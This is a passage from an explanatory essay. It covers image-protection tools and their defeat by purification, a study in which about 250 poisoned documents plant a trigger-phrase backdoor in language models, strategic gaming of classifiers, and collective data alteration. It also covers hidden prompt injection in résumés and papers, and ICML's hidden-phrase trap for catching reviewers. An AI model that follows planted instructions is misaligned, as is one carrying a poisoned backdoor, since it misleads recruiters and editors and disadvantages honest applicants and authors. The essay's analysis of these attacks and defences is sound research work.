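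A University of Cambridge article about research on both tools calls Glaze passive and says that Nightshade actively corrupts the learning process. To succeed, Glaze only has to stop a forger from copying a particular artist, and everyone, including the forger, can still use the generator for other things, but Nightshade has to make the generator worse at something that other people use it for. Nightshade can benefit the artist only indirectly, if developers decide that taking pictures without permission is no longer worth the risk.

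If a developer finds the altered pictures and throws them away, an artist who only wanted her work left out of training has succeeded, but someone who hoped to damage the generator has failed. If the developer can clean the pictures and train on them anyway, both have failed.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) showed that a developer could do this. Since the protection tools are public, an attacker can run them on ordinary pictures to get pairs of clean and protected versions. The method trains a model on these pairs to pick out the added pattern and ignore the picture underneath. If it finds enough of a pattern in a new picture, it flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. In tests, it flagged 99.98 per cent of the Nightshade pictures, with no false alarms. The researchers report that it also works on Glaze and that a single model can recognise the patterns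 of several tools.

*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) attributes this success to how regular the patterns are. The patterns are subtle to the eye but have a much simpler structure than the pictures they alter, so a model can learn to separate the two. A less regular pattern might be harder to remove. However, *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that attackers can use a general-purpose image model instead of a special tool like LightShed. Its method cleans the pictures without having to learn from pairs of clean and protected versions.

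Artists had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times by 2025. LightShed's code is available only on request and for research, and the paper describes the work as a chance for attackers and defenders to develop better protection together. Like version 2.1 of Glaze, better tools could help protect pictures that artists have yet to post, but not pictures that developers have already collected.

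### About 250 documents

In one kind of poisoning, one person's files can affect a large model even though it learns from billions of others. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and put malicious documents in the training data. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested.

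Souly and colleagues found that the same 250 documents worked in both the smallest dataset, which had 6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest, which had 260 billion, even though their share of the data was about 43 times smaller in the largest. They saw a similar pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

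The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a certain trigger phrase. Gibberish is easy to measure and does limited harm. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents in the original training data could make a model write insecure code or give dangerous advice on command, or that the number would stay the same for models much larger than 13 billion parameters.

The figure also cannot be applied to Nightshade. A rare trigger phrase appears in almost no other documents, so almost nothing in the training data contradicts what the attacker teaches the model about it. If the target is a common word like "dog", a huge number of ordinary captioned pictures contradict the poisoned ones. The study is still a reason not to dismiss small-scale poisoning, because one person could publish 250 documents alone.

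### The state of protection in August 2026

The survey by Zhang and colleagues covers five kinds of protection for images, including face cloaks, unlearnable examples and Glaze. It grades each tool on whether it works against models its designers could not inspect, whether its changes to the image survive attempts to remove them, and how much it has been tested outside a laboratory. Most of the evidence comes from tests against opponents who do little or nothing to adapt to the protection.

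The survey lists 15 tools that, like Glaze and Nightshade, try to stop image generators from learning from a picture. It classes 11 of them as non-adaptive and only two as resistant to purification (deliberate attempts to clean the picture). By the survey's count, only two of the 15, including Glaze, have been externally evaluated. Another 34 tools aim to stop an already trained generator from editing a picture or reusing the face in it. Only three of these have been tested with outside services, and the survey found no evidence of sustained use for any of them.

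Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to the same order of moves that defeated Fawkes. The owner alters a picture once, and the other side can then clean it, switch to a different model, or learn to detect the alteration. They want researchers to stop promising complete prevention and instead measure how much extra data, computing power or effort it takes to get round a protection. By this standard, a tool that a determined company can defeat may still be worth using if it puts off a casual forger. But Hönig and colleagues cleaned the pictures using only simple, widely available tools, so getting round the protection may take little effort even for an amateur.

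Protections might also interfere with one another. Someone may want a photograph to resist recognition, training and editing at once, and the combined changes must still be too small to notice. Zhang and colleagues report that almost nothing is known about how these changes would interact.

Some methods help owners prove that a model was trained on their data, rather than preventing the training. One of these, Radioactive Data, makes small changes to images that leave a statistical trace in any model trained on them. An owner who can show that a company used her pictures may be able to hold it to account. But the evidence can be uncertain, because later training may weaken the trace and an attacker may try to remove or fake it.

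Researchers use different names for people who make the same kind of change to a picture. Zhang and colleagues call the owner of an image the protector and the company that wants to use it the adversary. Shan and colleagues had called the users of Fawkes attackers, and so did Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, though they remarked that the company is the one that wants to invade the user's privacy.

### What people commit to when they publish

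A person who posts a cloaked picture cannot withdraw the copies that others have made of it, so she has to decide whether to post it without knowing if the cloak will work against future models. If the cloak fails in two years, she has given a company usable photographs. People who posted only because they trusted the tool are then worse off than if it had never existed. Developers should therefore tell users realistically how long the protection may last. The alterations also reduce the quality of artists' published work from the start.

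Poisoned images are just as hard to recall. An artist who used Nightshade and later lets a university train on her work can give it the unaltered originals, but she cannot remove the alterations from copies in other people's datasets. *VOID* (2026), which presents another tool against imitation, acknowledges that widespread use of such alterations could make filtering more expensive, produce false alarms and interfere with legitimate uses of data. A large company can probably afford the filtering more easily than a volunteer who maintains a public image collection.

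When protection works, it may harm other people. A face cloak, like printed glasses, can get a stranger into trouble, as it might Bob in the example. Alice did not choose Bob and may never learn what happened to him. The company also shares the blame, because it used her photographs without asking and built a system that names the closest match.

Nightshade relies on damage to a model's other users to protect artists. A teacher who asks a generator for a picture of a dog and gets a cat may never have taken anything from an artist. Whether the artist may harm her to deter the developer is a moral question that better image processing will not settle, and it is separate from whether poisoning is lawful.

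## When is changing one's own data gaming, and when is it improvement?

Gaming means changing a measured feature to get a better decision without changing the quality that the feature stands for. A cloaked photograph still shows the same face, and someone wearing printed glasses is still the same person. But people applying for loans, jobs or university places can change the quality itself. A borrower who pays off a debt changes what appears on her form, but she may also become more likely to repay her next loan. Computer scientists have worked out when people will game a decision, what the drawbacks of stopping them are, and who bears those drawbacks.

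### Unread books in the attic

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A school could choose its pupils by the number of books at home, but this would stop working once parents found out and bought cheap books that nobody reads. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) open *Strategic Classification* with this example. They stress that gaming need not be dishonest or break any rule, and they connect it with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

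They treat the problem as a game with two moves. First the operator, whom they call Jury, publishes a rule f. Then each person, called Contestant, starts with features x and moves to whichever features x′ give the highest value of

f(x′) − cost(x, x′)

The rule gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for refusal, so a refused person will make any change that gets her accepted and costs less than 2. The operator moves first and knows the costs, so it can choose a rule that takes into account how people will change their data in response.

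Suppose a bank publishes a pass mark of 60. Before anyone reacts, the people who score 60 or above are exactly those who would repay. A loan is worth 3 to each applicant, and raising a score by 5 points costs 1, so an applicant gains by reaching the mark if it takes fewer than 15 points and breaks even at exactly 15. The bank then also lends to people who started between 45 and 60, who will default.

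The bank can respond by raising the mark to 75. Reaching it from below 60 costs more than the loan is worth, so those applicants give up, while everyone above 60 still has reason to reach it. The bank now accepts the right people, but an applicant at 65, who was already a good risk, has to spend 2 to get something worth 3.

| Score before any change | Pass mark 60 | Pass mark 75 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (would default) | Pays 2 and gets the loan | Would have to pay 5, so gives up |
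| 65 (would repay) | Gets the loan for nothing | Pays 2 and gets the loan |
| 80 (would repay) | Gets the loan for nothing | Gets the loan for nothing |

To choose 75, the bank had to know what points cost. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as the price of the extra books a family needs to go from 50 to 100. They prove that for general costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a local optimum, a rule that no small adjustment would improve, is also hard unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong. Both hardness results are for the worst case. In a test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the 2015 method beat a standard classifier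 even when there was only a little gaming and the spammers' costs were a rough guess.

A bank could also keep its rule secret. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues do not think secrecy is a robust defence, because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from decisions.

### What the defence costs good borrowers

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Smitha Milli and three co-authors consider what qualified people must spend to be accepted. If good borrowers' scores are spread evenly between 60 and 75, the higher mark costs them 1.5 on average, half of what the loan is worth to them. If they spend it only on raising their scores, the spending makes none of them a better borrower.

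The bank could compromise by setting the mark at 68. It would then accept people who started at 53 or above, and the applicant at 65 would spend only 0.6. Between 60 and 75, each point added to the mark keeps out more defaulters but makes good borrowers spend more. A bank that cares only about accuracy will set the mark at 75, because it doesn't bear the applicants' costs.

Also in 2019, Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan studied groups that face different costs. Suppose every 5 points costs a second group of applicants 2, perhaps because they have no savings to move around and no relatives who can lend them money for a week. They can raise their scores by at most 7.5 points. At a mark of 75, everyone in this group who starts below 67.5 gives up, including an applicant at 65 who would have repaid. An applicant from the first group with the same starting score gets the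 loan.

Lowering the mark to 67.5 would let in all the good borrowers in the second group, but it would also let in members of the first group who start as low as 52.5 and will default. Any mark between 67.5 and 75 would reject some good borrowers from the second group and accept some defaulters from the first. A separate mark for each group would fix the bank's accuracy, but it would hold applicants with identical forms to different standards. The first group's ability to game the rule therefore harms the second group, even though nobody in the second group has gamed it.

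These calculations depend on invented costs, and real ones are hard to measure. A loan may also be worth more to someone with no savings. If it is worth 6 to members of the second group, they will pay to raise their scores to 75 from anywhere above 60. The bank will then see no difference between the groups in its figures, even though the second group paid twice as much as the first for the same points.

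### Two ways to halve a number

The 2015 model does not account for people who actually improve. It compares each decision with the truth about the person's original features, which is the corrupted-instance definition of an attack. Suppose an applicant with a score of 55 pays off a loan for good and will now repay a new one. Under the model, accepting her is a mistake, and if the bank has raised its cutoff to 75, it will probably refuse her.

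*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by what a change causes. A person improves if her response to a decision rule makes the true outcome better, and games the rule if her response changes the prediction but not the outcome.

Suppose the bank adds a feature to its model for the share of available credit that an applicant is using. An applicant who owes £2,000 on a card with a £4,000 limit is using half. She can lower this to a quarter by paying off £1,000, which also reduces her monthly payments and probably makes her a safer borrower. She can also lower it to a quarter by opening a second card with the same limit and not using it, but she would still owe £2,000.

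Miller and colleagues apply the same test to a whole rule:

I(f) = average true outcome after people respond to f − average true outcome before

If 70 in 100 applicants would have repaid without responding to the rule, and 74 would repay after responding to it, then I(f) is 0.04 and the rule encourages improvement. Under this definition, the rule encourages gaming if I(f) is zero or negative.

### Why past loans cannot tell them apart

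The bank's records will show that people who use less of their credit default less often, but not whether opening an unused card makes a borrower less likely to default. The card might have no effect, help a borrower through a month without pay, or tempt her to borrow more. Miller and colleagues give the example of a software company that favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Good programmers may contribute because they are already good, or they may have become good by contributing. The company's data will show the same correlation either way, but rewarding contributions will produce better programmers only if contributing improves their skills.

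Intuition is a poor guide to which changes are improvements. Miller and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that rewarding employees for punctuality does not make them more productive, even though it sounds as if it would. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2019 how to design rules that steer people towards a chosen kind of effort, but Miller and colleagues observe that this work assumes the evaluator already knows which efforts lead to improvement.

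They prove that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge that a table of past loans does not supply. Imagine a program that takes data about a population and how hard each change is to make, and either finds a rule that encourages improvement or reports that none exists. The bank could describe to it a world in which people can change only the number of cards they hold. The program would find a rule if and only if the number of cards affects repayment, so the bank would learn whether it does. By asking similar questions about other features, the bank could work out what causes what, which means the program must already contain that causal knowledge or have a way to obtain it.

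One way to obtain it is to experiment. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gets around the hardness result by letting the decision-maker try different rules and observe people's outcomes. The method assumes that outcomes depend linearly on features. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) describes other work that uses the publication of new rules as a kind of natural experiment, though again only for predicting a number rather than for accepting or refusing people. A bank that learns this way is experimenting on its applicants, and some of them will be refused a loan because of a rule the bank was only testing.

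Miller and colleagues show that using only features that affect the outcome is neither necessary for encouraging improvement nor a reliable way to prevent gaming. A score on a coding test does not make anyone a better programmer, but if practising is easier than cheating, a company that hires by test score will still get better programmers. Conversely, debt does affect whether people can repay, but the applicant who cleared her card for one day changed her recorded debt without changing how much she owed for the rest of the month.

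The causal definition also doesn't settle whether the bank has lost anything. Suppose the bank wants to accept only applicants with at least a 60 per cent chance of repaying. One applicant would certainly repay, but the model scores her at 58. She opens a card she doesn't use, her score rises to 62 and the bank accepts her. She has gamed the rule, since her chance of repaying hasn't changed, but the bank has gained a good customer it would have turned away. Another applicant reduces his debts, which raises his chance of repaying from 40 to 50 per cent and his score from 50 to 62. He has improved, but by its own standard the bank should still have refused him. A bank that punishes all gaming will therefore reject some good customers whom its model scored too low.

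### A small group with an unusual dash

One applicant can change her own score, but in a large dataset her record has almost no effect on what the model learns. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, asked how many people have to act together before it does. They had in mind workers on gig platforms, where algorithms rank people and decide what work they see. A fraction α of the population forms a collective and agrees on a way to alter its data. The firm then trains on a mixture:

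P = α × P* + (1 − α) × P₀

P₀ is the data as people would normally supply them, and P* is the data after the collective's alteration. Suppose a platform for freelancers trains a model to tag résumés with skills. Members of the collective put an unusual dash in their résumés and label themselves web developers. They want the model to learn that the dash means web developer, so that later anyone who adds one will get the tag. Their success, S(α), is the share of résumés in the normal population that would get the tag if someone added the dash. The bound on it is

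S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

- α is the collective's share of the data. As it grows, (1 − α)/α shrinks and the guarantee improves.
- ξ (xi) is how common the signal is in unaltered data. If one normal résumé in a thousand contains the dash, ξ is 0.001.
- Δ (delta) measures the competition from other labels. Among unaltered résumés with the dash, it is the largest lead that any other label has over "web developer". It cannot exceed 1.
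- ε (epsilon) is how far the firm's model falls short of the best possible model for the data it received.

The bound holds because an ideal model gives any résumé with the dash the most common label among such résumés. If hardly anyone else uses the dash, most of those résumés come from members, even if members are a small share of the platform's users.

In the worst case for competition, Δ = 1, with an ideal model, ε = 0, and ξ at 0.001, a collective of 1 per cent has a success rate of at least 1 − 99 × 0.001, or about 90 per cent. With a collective of 0.1 per cent, the guarantee falls to almost zero, but a dash that is ten times rarer brings it back to about 90 per cent. A small group's power comes from the firm's skill at fitting its data, so a worse model weakens the guarantee too. If ε is 0.05, the guarantee for the 1 per cent collective falls from about 90 to about 85 per cent.

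Often people cannot choose their labels. A borrower cannot declare her own loan repaid, for example. In that case only members who already have the desired label add the signal, and the bound becomes

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(p × α)) × ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

where p is the smallest chance, over all possible sets of features, that someone has the desired label. If p is 0.1, the collective needs about 9 per cent of the population for the same 90 per cent guarantee, instead of 1 per cent.

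A collective can also try to stop a model from using a feature, such as the hour at which people apply for loans. The less the feature adds to the prediction, the fewer people this takes. But members must submit the labels that a model without the feature would predict, so the method is better suited to people who supply their own labels than to borrowers. Members also need statistics about the whole population, which individuals rarely have but a group can estimate by pooling its data.

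### Thirty thousand résumés

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a large freelancing platform. They used 25,000 to train a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict up to ten computing skills for each person, and kept the rest for testing. The collective was a random part of the training set, and its members inserted a rarely used dash after every 20 words. The researchers varied the size of the group and the details of the method over more than 2,000 training runs. They measured success by putting the dash into every test résumé and counting how often the model predicted the collective's chosen skill.

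When members could change their labels as well as their text, they consistently controlled the prediction with well under 0.5 per cent of the training set, or fewer than 125 résumés. When they could change only the text, they needed about 10 per cent of the people who already had the skill, or roughly 275 résumés for database administrators, 575 for web developers and 1,250 for software developers. With that many, the model reliably included the skill among its predictions but did not reliably rank it first.

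Other results fitted the theory. Training the model for longer made the collective more successful, as did randomising some of the labels in the rest of the data, which weakens the competing patterns. Putting the dash after every 10 words or every 50 made little difference, because its effect depends on nobody else using it. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues planted in the training data of language models of very different sizes are consistent with this, because their trigger phrase was also almost unique.

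The experiment matches the theory impressively well, but the platform in it did nothing to counter the members' changes. A platform that noticed the dash could remove it from every résumé with one line of code. Every member also followed the plan perfectly, which is much easier to arrange in a dataset than among freelancers who have never met. The model was small by current standards, and the task was tagging skills, with no money at stake.

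In the text-only version, every member's résumé is truthful and every label is correct, as was also the case for the ten loans that a group could repay to change a credit model. But the model trained on these résumés is still wrong about anyone who adds the dash without having the skill.

### Free riders and rival groups

Anyone who hears about the dash can use it without having helped to plant it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues use a standard argument from economics to show what follows. Suppose joining costs c, and outsiders get a fraction γ of the benefit that members get. Joining is worthwhile only if

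S(α) > c/(1 − γ)

If c is 0.2 and outsiders get half the benefit, people will join once success passes 0.4, and the collective will then sustain itself. If outsiders get 90 per cent of the benefit, success would have to exceed 2, but its maximum is 1. People would then join only if somebody paid them to take part or the members kept the dash to themselves.

There may also be more than one group. When Taylor Swift released a new recording of her album *Fearless* in 2021, fans shared tips for making the old version disappear. Fans of another singer might have other plans for the same playlists. If two collectives on the freelancing platform use the same dash but want different tags, and the model can give only one, the reasoning behind the bound implies that the larger collective gets its tag and the smaller one gets nothing. If they want the same tag, their sizes are added together.

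*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) describes how groups that coordinate changes to their data can differ, including in their aims, the changes they can make and their ability to measure their success. According to a summary of the paper, pairs of groups in its résumé tests helped or hurt each other depending on how each altered its text. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) extends the theory to any number of groups and finds that their sizes and the alignment of their goals matter in combination. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (May 2026) addresses the same problem. *Sync or Sink* (2025) adds members who follow instructions imperfectly, as real members would be expected to.

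*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to collective action. The firm's choice of training method also matters. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (2024) studies methods such as distributionally robust optimisation, which tries to reduce a model's errors on the groups it serves worst. The original bound accounts for such choices only through the single number ε.

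Privacy protection can also hinder collective action. Suppose a firm trains its model with differential privacy and limits any one record's influence to a factor of 1.1. One person can then raise the probability that training produces a given model by at most 10 per cent. Ten people acting together can raise it by a factor of up to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and fifty people by up to about 117. The guarantee therefore restrains small groups much more than large ones. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) finds that private training does make collective action harder, to a degree that depends on the size of the collective and the firm's privacy settings. A platform that adopts private training to protect its users' records also reduces their power over the model, whether or not it means to, and would weaken a ring of fraudsters in the same way.

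### Who should get the better score?

If we know enough about how hard it is for applicants to raise their scores, we can use this theory to identify who gains and who loses. With a cutoff of 60, applicants who start between 45 and 60 gain and the bank loses. With a cutoff of 75, the bank gains and good borrowers lose, especially those who find it harder to raise their scores. The analysis of collectives is less complete. Its bound measures how often the dash works, but not the harm to a freelancer who loses a job to someone using the dash or to a client who hires the wrong person.

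The bound is the same whether underpaid freelancers or fraudsters plant the dash, because α, ξ, Δ and ε have the same values, so we can't use it to decide who deserves the better outcome. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" and say that the members legitimately pursue their own interests. They also acknowledge that, technically, their results are close to research on poisoning and backdoor attacks. The freelancers are sympathetic because of the low pay, isolation and overwork that the paper describes on its first page, but the equations include none of these.

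Miller and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They write that people usually call gaming bad and improvement good, and usually mean good or bad for the system's operator. They cite Jenna Burrell and colleagues, who argue that people can exercise control over a rule by gaming it, and that this control can be legitimate even if no one improves.

The operator also chooses what counts as improvement. Suppose a credit card company trains its model to predict profit instead of repayment. A customer who clears her balance every month earns the company little interest. If she learns that the model favours profitable customers and starts to carry a debt she could have paid off, she actually becomes more profitable, which counts as improvement under the causal definition.

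## Is hidden text aimed at a language model an attack?

Freelancers who put an unusual dash in their résumés are trying to change what a platform's model will learn. A job applicant can also change how an already trained model treats her résumé by hiding a line of text in it. This would not work on the toy loan model, because the form only supplies numbers to a procedure the bank has already fixed.

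A language model's parameters are fixed too, but its task arrives together with the material it has to work on:

output = h(instructions + document; θ)

The plus sign means that a program joins the two texts end to end. The model produces its answer one token at a time, predicting each token from all the text before it. Developers mark where the document begins and train their models to follow the operator's text rather than the document's. But the model learns this only from examples, and nothing in the calculation enforces it. If the document contains a sentence phrased as an instruction, the model may respond as if the operator had written it. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) traces wider awareness of the problem to March 2023, when the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a personal web page could make Microsoft's Bing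 chatbot give false information.

Database programmers once had a similar problem with people typing commands into web forms. They largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, so the database never runs what a user types. Nobody has found an equally strict separation inside a language model, because the document's meaning has to affect the answer.

Ordinary prose doesn't separate data from commands either. "Please note that my grades fell while I was ill" is grammatically a command, but a recruiter reads it as information from the applicant and decides how much weight to give it. The problem starts when a model treats the applicant's sentence as an instruction from the employer.

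### NIST's classification

In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under three kinds of violation: availability, integrity and privacy. A hidden line would violate availability if it stopped a screening program from assessing anyone, integrity if it moved its author up the ranking, and privacy if it made an assistant disclose its user's files. The taxonomy also has a misuse heading, which includes prompt injection but not the indirect kind.

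These headings, like NIST's definition of an integrity violation, don't depend on who was entitled to do what. Suppose a conference hides an instruction in a paper to catch reviewers who use chatbots against its rules. If a reviewer's chatbot follows the instruction, the conference has changed the output for its own purposes, so its test falls under integrity, as does the applicant's white text. The table separates the cases by who hides the text and why.

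| Who hides the text | Where | Who is not meant to notice | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicant | Their own résumé | The recruiter | A better ranking |
| Author | Their own paper | The reviewer | A favourable review |
| Conference organiser | Other people's papers | The reviewer | To find out who used a language model |
| Company | A link on its own website | The person who clicks | To make that person's assistant recommend it |
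| Website owner | Their own website | Human visitors | To slow down programs that copy pages against the owner's wishes |

### White type in résumés

In 2025 Louis Taylor, a British recruiter, turned all the text in a résumé black and found an instruction at the bottom for ChatGPT to call the candidate exceptionally well qualified. The 23-year-old applicant had got the idea from TikTok. He did not get the job, but he told a reporter that he saw nothing wrong with it. The case appears in *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star, a Malaysian paper. The hiring platform Greenhouse estimated that 1 per cent of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick. ManpowerGroup, a staffing firm, said it finds hidden text in about 10 per cent of the résumés it scans with AI.

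*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how common this is. The researchers examined 196,682 résumés from July 2019 to December 2025, supplied by the recruitment software company hireEZ, which also took part in the research. Their detector looks for text that people can't see, such as type smaller than 4 points or almost the same colour as the page. It then uses a language model to classify each passage as deliberate manipulation or a formatting accident. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1 per cent.

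Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but the true figure could be lower or higher. They checked a sample by hand and estimated that about 14 per cent of the flags were false alarms, often decorative text or fragments of watermarks. If that rate holds throughout, about 1,750 of the flagged résumés, or 0.9 per cent of the whole collection, contain real manipulations. They also checked 100 unflagged résumés and found nothing hidden. With a sample that small, the detector could still be missing one or two cases in every hundred, which would double or triple the estimate.

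More than 90 per cent of the flagged résumés contained no instruction, only hidden lists of skills, descriptions of experience or other job-related text. The published percentages imply that only about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, contained a command to a model. In 2019, before employers commonly screened with language models, applicants were already hiding keywords to get past software that searched for particular words. Zhang and colleagues suspect that hidden qualifications remain popular because screening programs often sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education before scoring it. A false qualification then ends up in the field where the program looks for it. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on this kind of screening, adds that planting qualifications can be more reliable than planting instructions.

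Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University press release about the study, reports that the number of résumés with hidden text rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. That figure overstates how fast the practice is growing, because the increase came from growth in the total number of résumés. In the part of the collection that covers those months, the share with hidden text fell from about 1.5 to 1.0 per cent. In the longer series, the share was between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent until the end of 2023, reached about 1.2 per cent in 2024, and fell back to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025.

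Nobody knows how often the trick gets people hired. The research team decided on ethical grounds not to test this. One graduate told the New York Times that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her normal résumé, and six from about 30 after she added hidden prompts. But she sent the two batches at different times, and we don't know how many of the employers used a language model.

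Controlled experiments are more informative about rankings. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) added self-promotional text to résumés without adding any qualifications. The text reliably raised an applicant's ranking when the résumés were of similar quality and few applicants used it, but the benefit disappeared once the practice became widespread. When candidates differed in quality, the text helped less on average, but it sometimes moved a weaker candidate above a stronger one. The practice therefore harms other applicants as well as the employer. If those applicants add the same text, nobody gains, and anyone who still sends an honest résumé may be at a disadvantage.

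Fame Razak, a consultant in London who tried the trick, argued that if recruitment agencies may use AI, "then surely it's OK for me." This would be a good argument for using a chatbot to write a résumé, but hidden text also deceives the recruiter. When a model repeats a hidden line, the recruiter mistakes the applicant's opinion of himself for the software's assessment. This misleads her even if he is as good as he claims. Hidden keywords are a milder case if the applicant has the skills, since he could have listed them in visible text. If he lacks them, he has made a false claim and hidden it from the recruiter, the only reader who might question it.

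Some applicants may not know that their résumés contain hidden text. Tianlong Chen, one of the researchers, told Kingery that some applicants may have used templates that already included it. The study nonetheless calls the flagged résumés malicious. Natalie Park, a recruiter in North Carolina, rejects anyone whose résumé contains hidden text, so she may be rejecting people who didn't know it was there.

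### Requests for praise in research papers

Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference asks other researchers to review it. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's investigation *'Positive review only'* found hidden requests for good reviews in 17 preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. Lin searched again on 7 July and found 18, but the same searches on four other preprint sites found none. These counts include only papers that still had the text in their public version. Other authors may have put it in the copy they sent to reviewers but deleted it from the public one.

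Hidden text can influence a language model's output. Lin cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own tests, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism.

Some of the authors said they were only catching reviewers who broke the rules. A professor at Waseda University in Japan told Nikkei Asia that the text was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI, which many conferences forbid. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025), the computer scientist Nil Mamano interviewed another author, who compared the hidden text to putting hot sauce in your lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since nothing happens if nobody breaks the rules. This author also had good reason to complain, because a reviewer who had probably used a language model had recommended rejecting an earlier paper and then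 ignored the author's replies. The other two reviewers leaned towards accepting it, but the editors did not find a replacement reviewer.

The wording of the prompts does not support this defence. A trap has to produce a sign that someone can recognise later. Of the 18 prompts Lin collected, ten ask for a positive review, three for a recommendation to accept the paper, and two for both. An editor who received such a review would have no reason to suspect a chatbot, because people write favourable reviews too. The other three prompts are longer and work even less well as traps. They tell the model which strengths to praise and ask it to include a few minor, easily fixed weaknesses. The resulting review would look balanced, so the reviewer would be harder to catch.

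The comparison with hot sauce fails for the same reason. Hot sauce in a lunch hurts the person who steals it, but a hidden request for praise helps the author and leaves the careless reviewer unharmed. It harms authors with competing papers, who have done nothing wrong. Lin points out that a genuine trap could tell the model to review a different paper. Mamano asked the author he interviewed about neutral wording of this kind. The author had not considered it at the time, and said a reviewer who noticed something odd could easily work around it. But Mamano notes that a hidden prompt can ask for something inconspicuous, such as a made-up citation, which would expose the reviewer without helping the paper.

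The text alone does not prove that every author meant to cheat. Many of the prompts are almost identical, which suggests that people copied them from one another, and Mamano's interviewee got the idea from a post on X. Lin therefore calls the practice a questionable research practice, a category less serious than deliberate fraud. An author at KAIST, a South Korean university, told Nikkei Asia that inserting the text was inappropriate and that the team's paper would not go ahead at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

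ICML took a stricter view. In a 2025 statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced, it called such prompts scientific misconduct, even though its reviewers were not allowed to use language models. It compared the authors to someone who offers a reviewer a bribe, which is wrong even though the reviewer should refuse it. The comparison is useful but imperfect, since a bribed reviewer knows about the bribe, while a reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot may not know that the author is influencing the answer. ICML's current rules, *Peer-review Ethics*, forbid authors from inserting text to manipulate language models. The organisers may reject every submission by any author of such a paper, including a co-author who did not know about the text.

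### A conference sets its own trap

The 2025 statement accepted hidden prompts intended to detect reviewers who use language models, and ICML itself added such prompts for its 2026 conference. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) described the method in March 2026. ICML had two policies for reviewers, one that banned language models and one that allowed limited help from them. It applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

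The test worked as follows:

1. The organisers made a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two at random for each paper.
2. They added hidden text to the paper's PDF telling any language model to use both phrases in its review.
3. They searched for the phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use a language model.
4. A person checked every match, partly to make sure that the reviewer was not just mentioning the hidden text.

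The chance of picking any particular pair of phrases was less than one in ten billion. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review, across all reviews, at 0.0001. They found violations in 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1 per cent of all reviews. The count is a minimum because the method was public for almost the entire review period, it catches only people who copy a chatbot's text without much editing, and models do not always follow the instruction. In tests before the deadline, most models followed it more than 80 per cent of the time.

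ICML used the same technique as the authors, but its phrases did not favour any paper, and they gave the organisers accurate information about how a reviewer had worked. The reviewers had also agreed in advance to the rule ICML was enforcing. Teachers who hide instructions in assignments so that chatbot-written essays will contain odd words are in a similar position, at least if they have told students not to use chatbots. But the test is only fair if someone checks the results, because a blind student whose screen reader reads the hidden instruction aloud might include the words in good faith.

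Hidden text can cause harm even when its aim is legitimate. ICML caught 506 people breaking the agreement. It rejected 497 papers because their designated reviewers, 398 people in all, were among those caught. The rejections also affected any co-authors who had followed the rules. ICML's trap also depends on altering files that other people wrote.

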